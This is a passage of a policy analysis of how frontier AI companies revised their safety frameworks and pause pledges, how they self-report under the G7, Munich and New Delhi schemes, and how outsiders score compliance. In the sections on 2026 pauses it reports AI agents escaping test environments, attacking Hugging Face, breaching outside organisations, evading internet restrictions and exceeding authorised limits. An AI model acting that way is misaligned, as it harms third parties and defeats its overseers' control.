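OpenAI set its own deadlines for reporting incidents and can change them. Companies can also change the safety frameworks they use to carry out their Seoul commitments. A company that does so remains a signatory, because the British government's list records which companies signed but not what they currently promise.

Companies present their frameworks as the way they keep their pledges. Anthropic wrote in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that the policy "helps satisfy" its White House and Seoul commitments. OpenAI presented its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which predates the Seoul summit, as a way of meeting the national pledge of July 2023. A company can therefore change what its pledge requires in practice by editing its framework.

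### OpenAI's exception for competitors

OpenAI's first framework had four levels of risk, from Low to Critical, and allowed the release of models rated Medium. The critical commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes how the April 2025 version kept only the top two levels.

In its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This promise is close to paragraph IV of the Seoul text, but it is weak because OpenAI hadn't yet worked out those safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical commentary, points out this gap and objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

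The new version also has an exception that paragraph IV lacks. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

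The public announcement is the most useful condition, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had lowered its requirements. The other conditions are weaker than they look. If a dangerous system is already available without safeguards, a second one may add little to the overall risk, so OpenAI could meet the condition on overall risk fairly easily. And if "more protective" means more protective than the rival, OpenAI could meet that condition with very weak safeguards when the rival has almost none.

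A company can also narrow its framework by removing a risk. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). It also split up its model autonomy category. It kept the thresholds for self-improvement but left a model's ability to survive and copy itself for further research. OpenAI reasonably explained that it did not yet understand that threat well enough, but without a threshold, the threat can't trigger a halt.

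A company can also narrow a pledge without editing it, by changing how it interprets the wording. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model to reach the High level for cyberattacks. Safety experts said that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework required against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also operate independently over long periods, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

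The experts' reading fits the text better. The framework lists the safeguards for large-scale internal use of any model at this level, without mentioning autonomy. OpenAI relied on the phrase "in conjunction with", which comes from the neighbouring column describing the risk, not the safeguards. The dispute took on practical importance in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune notes that they reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet even OpenAI's narrower condition.

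### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the clearest promise to pause development and has changed it the most. Its original 2023 policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. By May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly promised that "we will pause training" if it could not yet secure a model that needed stronger protection and a new model in training proved equally capable. The pause would last until the protection was in place. Anthropic would also withdraw a deployed model if even temporary measures could not make it safe enough.

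A footnote in that version already allowed an exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made the footnote the basis of the policy. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

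| Situation when safeguards fall short | Version 2.2 (2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| Anthropic has no clear lead, and some competitors lack strong safeguards | Pause, but it might lower the safeguards it requires | No promise to delay |

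The last row matters most in a close race. It also covers many uncertain cases, because Anthropic requires "clear evidence" of its own lead or "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor before either promise applies. The company admits that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgment.

Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A model's ability to help make biological weapons triggers neither promise, though it could have led to a pause under the old policy. For models that could help design new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, but it recommends that the industry meet a higher standard, with security good enough to stop even well-resourced attackers.

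The new policy is stronger on openness. Anthropic promises to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months and to have outsiders review some of them. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". These additions help Anthropic meet the Seoul promises about transparency, but they don't replace a promise to halt.

### Four more versions in five months

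Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it "remain[s] free" to pause even when the policy does not require it, according to its log of changes. The clarification adds no obligation, since any company is free to pause.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The trust did not gain the power to order a pause.

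Other edits changed the thresholds. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a model that can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, a harder standard to meet. But it also lowers the damage that counts, from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable with it, so the change isn't simply a weakening.

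The threshold for automated research matters more, because it determines when the two promises to delay apply. Anthropic says a model reaches it if AI doubles the rate of progress. If capability normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would produce two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Version 3.4 adds that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only keep progress from slowing down.

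Suppose growth would have fallen from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, since two years of threefold growth make ninefold growth. But total progress is no faster than before, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed on this basis. It defines the threshold this way because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, not a steady trend. That aim is reasonable, though it means AI could be doing a large share of the research before the promises apply.

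Anthropic has also widened this threshold. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, even without acceleration. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version listed in METR's *Published company policies* on 19 November.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind had made its promises conditional by the Seoul deadline. The company wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It argued that some safeguards do much less good if only one company applies them. The document counted as a published framework, but it did not repeat the unconditional promise of paragraph IV.

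Meta at first promised to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Because this threshold included a comparison with rivals, it worked as another competitor exception, one Meta could use without announcing it.

The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta later weakened their pledges to pause, but its summary does not give the old and new wording, so this finding is less firmly established than the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute also credits both companies with improvements. Google DeepMind added misalignment, the internal use of models, and manipulation, which OpenAI had demoted as a risk. Meta described its risks in more detail and added provisions on loss of control. A framework can therefore become more thorough while its promise to stop becomes weaker, and counting its features would show only the improvement.

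### Do the changes break the Seoul commitments?

OpenAI and Anthropic each revised their framework and published the changes and their reasons. Under a literal reading of the Seoul clause that lets approaches evolve, these revisions did not break either company's commitments.

Whether the promise itself survives is a separate question.

| Company | What the framework promised earlier | What changed | Does the promise to halt survive? |
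|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No release above Medium risk | Halts at High and Critical, with an exception for competitors | Mostly, with the exception |
| Anthropic | "we will pause training" | Delays only in two situations that depend on competitors | Only in those situations |
| Google DeepMind | Measures that "may depend on" other developers | Weaker pause pledge, according to the Future of Life Institute | It was already conditional |
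| Meta | Halt if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Weaker pause pledge, according to the Future of Life Institute | It was already conditional |

Anthropic's current policy allows it, in some circumstances, to proceed with the kind of model it promised at Seoul to halt. If the Seoul text permits this, paragraph IV requires signatories to do little more than explain why they no longer follow it.

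The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic has broken its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone at the company, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key promises if other developers did not make similar ones. The author concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making promises it could not later abandon.

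The 2025 footnote supports the defence's claim that Anthropic gave warning. But the footnote described an exception for cases where a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without proper safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0, and again in July, that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the firm promise and used the exception if that situation arose. Changing the policy early was more candid than relying on a footnote in the middle of a race, but it also meant dropping the promise before it had been tested.

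### Does stopping alone reduce the danger?

Anthropic's main argument is that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators.

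The argument is strongest when the danger is deliberate misuse, because criminals who want help with a weapon can use a rival's unprotected model instead.

A company that stops alone can still reduce the risk of accidents, because each company's model could cause one. Suppose three companies each run an independent 2% risk that a model escapes control and causes a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.9%. If one company stops and the others carry on unchanged, the chance falls by about a third, to 4.0%. These figures are invented, and the benefit would be smaller if the others sped up to take the stopped company's place.

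Another objection is that the Seoul commitments were supposed to address this problem. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all accepted the same unconditional paragraph as Anthropic. If they all kept it, a company that stopped because of it would have little reason to fear that those four would release an equally dangerous model without safeguards. The argument for exceptions therefore relies on the expectation that other signatories will break or weaken their promises, or that companies outside the agreement, such as DeepSeek, will catch up. The second worry is harder to dismiss because the commitments don't apply to companies that never signed them.

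The seven reviewers on the Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause. They thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry and, according to the institute, called it "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns.

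The companies' own documents support the panel's view of Anthropic. OpenAI's pledge can fairly be called "weakened" but not "voided", because its framework still includes a halt at the Critical level. The panel urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes to the pause pledge, but its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta did not include this.

Anthropic has dropped most of its obligation to pause, but it says it would "strongly consider pausing" even where its policy does not require a delay. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a panel member, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", which overstates Anthropic's position.

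### Can a promise that depends on rivals be a commitment?

A conditional promise to halt an AI model can be a real commitment, provided that outsiders can see when the condition applies and the company doesn't get to decide whether it does. Someone who agrees to sell a house if the buyer gets a mortgage is committed in the same way, because both sides can check whether the buyer got one, and the seller must sell if they did.

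OpenAI's exception partly meets this standard. The company must keep its safeguards unless a rival releases a dangerous system, which is at least a public event, and it must say when it uses the exception. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, the company has no duty to delay until it has strong evidence about its rivals. Much of that evidence is private, so an outsider could rarely show that the duty had begun.

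Conditional promises can also fail to take effect. Suppose two companies each promise to delay a dangerous model if the other has strong safeguards. If neither has them, both can proceed without breaking a promise. If one company instead promises unconditionally, it must delay until it has strong safeguards. Once it has them, the other company's condition is met, and that company must delay its own dangerous model. An unconditional promise can therefore influence a rival as well as the company that makes it, a benefit Anthropic gave up.

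Anthropic would answer that the rival might never respond, and that an honest conditional promise is better than an unconditional one the company would abandon under pressure. This is a persuasive reason to rewrite a framework, but a weaker reason to stay on a list of companies that promised to halt without exceptions. A signatory in this position could ask the British and South Korean governments to record its reservation next to its name.

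### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. These pauses are the best available evidence of whether companies will stop when their models become dangerous, regardless of what their frameworks require.

| What stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Some internal work on OpenAI's Astra model, August | Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks | Until the work met tougher security standards |
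| OpenAI's training of models for release, by reinforcement learning | The Astra finding and the Hugging Face breach | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run of such training | The same | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | Followed the discovery that its models had breached outside organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training |
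| Most other training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models, September | An agent got past internet restrictions on 20 September | No fixed end date |
| OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | Shelved |

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the August pauses at OpenAI. Anthropic gave its own account on 31 August. OpenAI itself announced the broader September pause, and Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report about the release shelved that month. The Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites, so its cause is less certain than it appears in the table.

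The first pause came closest to following from a framework. OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. When it thought that Astra might have reached that level, it stopped some of the work but not all of it, and it was also rewriting the framework. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

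OpenAI may have complied with paragraph IV, since it was free to continue if the new safeguards kept the risk below its threshold. But version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025, had not defined the Critical safeguards, so OpenAI was working out the standard while deciding whether Astra could meet it. An outsider would have had no fixed standard to check Astra against.

The other pauses look more like case-by-case decisions. The two-week training pause followed an incident, not a test result that the framework linked to a pause of that length. OpenAI said its new measures were part of a general tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic had not promised in its policy to halt external evaluations after a security failure. It used the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April.

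The pauses are evidence that companies will, at least sometimes, give up training time for safety. OpenAI also accepted a lasting burden, because its new monitoring of the most capable training runs takes about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The article also reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Both companies stopped work without waiting for their rivals to agree, although they had argued for taking rivals into account.

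That isn't necessarily inconsistent. A company that secures its own test systems prevents its own accidents, whatever its competitors do, and it is unlikely to lose its competitive position by pausing for a few weeks. Paragraph IV calls for a harder step, which is giving up a model for as long as its risks remain too high. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the nearest example, but it stopped a public release, not all development of the model.

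Several of the pauses came after real organisations had been breached, although a threshold is meant to stop work before harm occurs. It is also unclear who will apply OpenAI's thresholds in future. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups, but this is weak evidence because the summary is AI-generated.

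Companies may also become freer to rewrite their voluntary frameworks as laws take over some of the frameworks' functions. OpenAI covers its legal duties, including those under the EU AI Act, in a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, and continues to "use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework as its own approach. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. This separation lets a voluntary framework go further than the law, but it also allows a company to weaken its promise to halt without changing the document it wrote for regulators.

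## What companies report about their own compliance

Outsiders know about most of these revisions and pauses because the companies announced them. They also rely on what companies choose to disclose to judge compliance with several international pledges. The G7 governments have done the most to make such disclosures regular, by having the OECD ask organisations a common set of questions about how they apply the Hiroshima code of conduct.

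### How a report reaches the public

The OECD tested its questionnaire in the summer of 2024 and took comments from industry, academia and civil society, according to Brookings. Companies could therefore help shape the questions they would later answer.

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, contains 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Companies answer mostly in their own words and declare that the information is accurate. A company that does very little could still submit a complete and honest report. The OECD publishes the answers in full without reviewing or verifying them, and warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code.

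### Who has reported

Thirteen companies promised to take part when the scheme opened in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). The OECD was accepting reports until 15 April. It had published reports from twelve of the companies by 23 April and published Amazon's on 31 October.

Nineteen organisations submitted the first batch of reports, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The total for 2025 reached 25, and the total for 2026 was 35 by late November.

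| Reported in | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Both years | 16 | Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, Fujitsu, Google, Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, MGOIT, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Rakuten, Salesforce, TELUS |
| 2025 only | 9 | ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital, West Lake |
| 2026 only | 19 | Artefact, By My Side Labs, Cognisant, Cohere, Criteo, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Felaris Global, Jus Mundi, Karavela, League, Malt, Odysai, OneTreck, OpenText, RATP, SUHUL, Ubie, Zaion |

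Google's place among the 2026 reporters is an inference from an unnamed American entry.

The number of reports rose by 40%, but the number from Seoul signatories stayed at five, because Cohere joined and Amazon dropped out. Most of the growth came from organisations that build no frontier models, such as RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. The OECD had wanted this wider participation. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire, launched in May 2026, is simpler for small organisations and has separate questions for organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that only use AI (OECD, 2026).

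Six of the 20 Seoul signatories have reported at least once. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai never have. The Chinese companies may not have been eligible, since the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* makes eligibility depend on where an organisation is based. That can't explain the absence of Meta and xAI, which are American, like OpenAI. Failing to report breaks a commitment only if the company had promised to report.

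In May 2026, more than 50 organisations promised to complete the new questionnaire. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a report on the OECD's list, and Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those without one. The OECD had encouraged organisations to report by 1 September, in time for its next analysis, but it accepts reports at any time, so these companies are slow but not in breach. The publication dates don't show who met the September date, because 31 of the 35 reports are dated 2 October.

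### What the OECD found

The OECD's working paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed reports from 20 organisations. The OECD now says it covers all 25 reports from 2025, but five of those were published in October or later, after *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) had discussed the analysis on 30 September.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that larger technology companies described more advanced evaluation methods and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish model cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which the public can't read. Most companies told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical measures such as watermarks.

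The OECD concluded that transparency was "becoming a norm, not an exception". A sample of twenty organizations that volunteered can't establish that, because the companies least willing to be open are the least likely to volunteer.

The reports were also hard to compare. Hersey attributes their wide variation partly to the loosely structured questionnaire. Participants asked for clearer guidance but strongly opposed any ranking of reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty. Their concern is reasonable, because a company that admitted to having no programme for detecting insider threats might rank below one that wrote three vague paragraphs about security culture. But without some form of comparison, governments can't easily tell from the reports which companies are behind.

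### A complete answer that tells the reader little

Question 1d of the first questionnaire called for a yes-or-no answer on whether an organisation uses incident reports, including those shared by others, to help identify risks. OpenAI and Anthropic each answered "yes" without elaborating. Both answers are complete and probably true, but a company that had read one incident report could give the same answer as one that had analysed thousands and changed its tests as a result.

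Google also answered "yes" and added a comment at the end of the section. Much of the comment is about user feedback, such as clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. It also mentions an agreement to share information with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This is more informative, but Google still doesn't name any risk it found through an incident report.

Longer answers can have the same weakness. The OECD also asked when and how testing takes place in secure environments. OpenAI replied that it restricts access to authorised users, keeps audit logs and monitors for security. These measures mainly control people's access, so a reader could not have judged from them whether a model could escape the environment, as happened before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack came 15 months after the report, so it doesn't show that the answer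 was false when OpenAI gave it.

Over 30 of Anthropic's 39 answers do little more than refer readers to its Transparency Hub, a section of its website. This avoids repetition, and the hub may well contain more than a questionnaire could hold. But Anthropic can edit the hub at any time, so the OECD's copy of the answers does not preserve what the company claimed in April 2025.

### The Munich accord

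The companies that signed the 2024 accord on AI in elections had no questionnaire to fill in. They promised to develop tools, such as watermarks, for identifying AI-generated content, assess their models for election risks, detect deceptive content on their platforms, and respond to it, for example by labeling it. They also promised to share methods across the industry, be open with the public about their policies, work with outside experts, and educate voters.

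Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wondered in *Governing* whether signatories of the AI Elections Accord would report at least quarterly on their progress and spending. Their one joint opportunity to report was a set of updates on the accord's website. According to the accord's *Progress Update*, these covered February to September 2024, and so ended before the American presidential election in November.

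A year after the signing, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the 27 signatories had said about their compliance. It used the website updates, replies to a request from the Brennan Center, and replies to a letter from Mark Warner, then chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee.

| Who asked | When | How many companies responded |
|---|---|---|
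| Senator Warner | May 2024 | 85% |
| The accord's website | For publication in September 2024 | Fewer than half |
| The Brennan Center | December 2024 | 12 of 27 |

Six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The difference in response rates suggests that companies feel more pressure to answer a senator than a research institute, though Warner also had the advantage of asking first, before most of the year's attention to AI and elections had passed.

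The Brennan Center wrote to the companies on 18 December and asked them to reply by 16 January and, if possible, to address each numbered commitment. Amazon (2025) answered 12 days late with a general account of its work on responsible AI. It described invisible watermarks on AI-generated images and video, which are relevant to the accord, but did not mention elections. On the accord, Google only referred the Brennan Center to its existing update on the website.

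The researchers rated each company on each commitment as met, partly met, or not met. They accepted every claim as true without checking it against outside evidence. Across the three opportunities, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments, or a little over five.

These ratings measure how fully companies reported, not how they behaved. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that sent no report, and the other 34.5% to companies whose reports skipped a commitment. A "not met" is therefore not evidence that a company did nothing. Anthropic, for example, received one because its letter to Warner covered seven commitments but left out public education.

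Google received different ratings for the same promise on public education, depending on how much detail it gave. Its short website update was rated "partly met", while its letter to Warner, which cited €25 million of funding and election information panels, was rated "met". The Brennan Center reduced this problem in its overall scores by using each company's best rating from the three opportunities.

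A company's silence can fairly count against it here, as under the Seoul text, because openness with the public was one of the eight commitments. The Brennan Center concluded that companies had been able to claim public goodwill without accounting for what they did next. It recommended more detailed reporting rules and independent audits, paid for from a fund to which all signatories would contribute.

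### The New Delhi commitments

The first of the two commitments from the February 2026 New Delhi summit is to improve understanding of how people use AI, to support policy on jobs and other matters, PTI reported. The second is to strengthen evaluations of how AI performs in different languages and cultures.

Telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists nine participants: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. Fortune (2026) called the pact's two commitments "safety commitments", but they have little in common with the Seoul text. Neither sets a limit on risk or a condition for halting. The commitment on language evaluations comes closest to addressing safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil.

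Companies can choose their own evaluation tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. This makes it hard to judge whether a company has followed through, even when it publishes something. One company could release global usage statistics and another could release a test of its model in Hindi, and both could say they had kept the pledge.

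Crediting the pledge with the result would be harder still. In its April 2025 report to the OECD, ten months before the summit, Anthropic already referred readers to its research on the economic effects of AI. Another such study would fit the first New Delhi commitment, but the company might well have published it without the pledge.

### Comparing the three

| | G7 code | Munich accord | New Delhi commitments |
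|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline for reports | Target dates only; reports accepted at any time | None in the accord; one round of updates in September 2024 | None known |
| Common questions | Yes; 39 in the first version | No; only the eight commitments as headings | None known; companies choose their methods |
| Verification | None; companies declare that their answers are accurate | None; the Brennan Center accepted companies' claims | None known |
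| Public record of who stayed silent | No official one; outsiders can compare lists | Only through the Brennan Center's review | None known |

The G7 scheme is the best designed of the three, mainly because it uses the same questions for every company, but its weakness is that companies don't have to answer them. Meta joined both the Munich accord and the New Delhi commitments but has never reported under the G7 code, so signing pledges doesn't reliably show that a company will report.

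The cheapest improvement would be to publish which organisations have not reported. The OECD already has the names of those that promised in May 2026 to report, and could list them and mark the ones that haven't. Verifying the reports would cost much more, because someone would need access to internal documents and the expertise to assess them. The Brennan Center's proposed common audit fund would cover that cost, but companies that won't answer a questionnaire are unlikely to pay for an audit.

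### What a self-report can prove

A self-report is good evidence of what a company claims on a given date. That has some value even if nobody checks the claim at the time, because journalists and researchers can compare it with later events. Specific claims are the most useful. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 report that more than 100 outside testers had examined GPT-4o before its launch, and one of those testers could contradict this if it were untrue. Google's statement that it tests models in "appropriately secured environments" is too vague for anyone to contradict in this way.

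A company's report does not prove that its claims are true or that it acted because of the pledge. Google's report on the G7 code cites a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, which the company has run since November 2010, 13 years before the code existed. Some reported practices may owe more to law than to any pledge, since companies often mentioned EU legislation as an influence on their approach, according to Hersey.

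Companies also cite one pledge as evidence that they are keeping another. When the Brennan Center asked about the national White House commitments, Google listed signing the Seoul commitments as progress on sharing information, and the Munich accord as progress on labelling AI-generated content. It cited the accord again in its report to the OECD. Signing a pledge can lead to action, but it is still a promise, so counting it as progress makes a company look more compliant each time it signs another.

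Several participants in the G7 scheme told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This effect is modest and also self-reported, but it is the clearest sign that the scheme changed anything, because the practices companies describe may have existed before it. The OECD could learn more by asking companies when and why they adopted each practice, which it did not do in any of its 39 questions.

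## How outsiders score compliance

Outside researchers who score companies on their pledges mostly use the same policies, model cards and reports that the companies write about themselves and give to governments. The researchers add a fixed set of questions and score every company, including those that published nothing.

The most complete outside study of compliance covers a national pledge, the White House commitments of 2023. It is still relevant to the Seoul commitments because they list the same eight practices.

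### Eight commitments and 480 marks

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no indicators from the White House text, with two to seven for each commitment. They scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, giving 480 scores. A company earned a point if the researchers found one of its own documents showing that it had done what the indicator describes. Otherwise it got zero, whether it had published too little or nothing.

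The researchers excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so a company did not lose marks when a journalist reported that it had broken a commitment. They also excluded anything published after 31 December 2024. The next table lists the commitments and gives the reasons for the highest and lowest scores.

| White House commitment (national) | Indicators | OpenAI's marks | Apple's marks | Average of all 16 companies |
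|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team models, internally and with outside experts | 3 | 3 | 0 | 35% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 4 | 1 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 2 | 0 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 | 0 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images, for instance with watermarks | 4 | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and suitable uses | 7 | 5 | 1 | 64% |
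| Do research on risks to society | 4 | 3 | 2 | 55% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 0 | 35% |
| **Total** | **30** | **25 (83%)** | **4 (13%)** | **53%** |

OpenAI scored 25 out of 30 marks, or 83.3%. It lost two marks on public reporting, for not describing its model's limitations or suitable uses. It lost the other three on detecting insider threats, giving its trust and safety team enough resources or authority, and helping citizens understand AI, a mark that no company earned.

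Because every indicator counts equally, public reporting carries three and a half times as much weight as rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Nothing in the pledge justifies that ratio. If each commitment counted equally, OpenAI would score 85%, Apple 11% and the average company 49%. The broad picture would stay the same, but the order of companies with similar scores would change, with Microsoft overtaking Google.

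Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 75.6%. All four researchers then settled the rest by discussion. Roughly half of the final marks were yeses, so two people marking at random in that proportion would also have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A one-mark gap, such as that between OpenAI (25) and Anthropic (24), means very little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for disagreement between scorers to explain.

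The paper gives inconsistent scores for the protection of model weights. In the abstract, the average is 17% and eleven companies score zero. In the table of scores, Palantir has all three marks, which leaves ten companies at zero and raises the average to 23%. The intended average is probably 17%, because according to the text no company got full marks, and the overall score it gives for Palantir fits only if Palantir got zero here.

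The overall average also varies slightly between versions. Wang and colleagues give 54% in the conference paper's abstract, 53.3% in its results, and 52% in the abstract they supplied for the journal's web page. The table of scores adds up to 256 marks out of 480, which is 53%. Removing Palantir's three disputed marks would lower the average by less than one percentage point.

### Which companies scored well

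The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership alone was enough to earn the marks for two of the information-sharing indicators, which explains a small part of the gap. Without those two indicators, the gap shrinks from 34 points to 30.

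Companies that signed early also scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that two extra months made the difference, and suggest that the commitments were already a better fit for the first group's business. Inflection's score supports this explanation, since it was the only July signatory outside the forum and its 37% was below the September average.

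Ten of the 16 companies have signed the Seoul commitments, although Nvidia did so only after the study's cut-off. Their scores average 63%, compared with 37% for the six that never signed. The signatories' average is a rough guide to how well they had documented the eight best practices by the end of 2024. The gap between the two groups can't show that signing improved anything, because the ten include all the forum members, which were likely to score well anyway.

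All of these scores describe 2024. They predate the late model cards of 2025, the incidents of 2026 and most of the published safety frameworks, so they don't measure how well the companies comply today.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgment rather than fixed questions. For its July 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (Zhipu) answered.

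Seven outside specialists in machine learning and AI policy then graded the companies. Each reviewer covered the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
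|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
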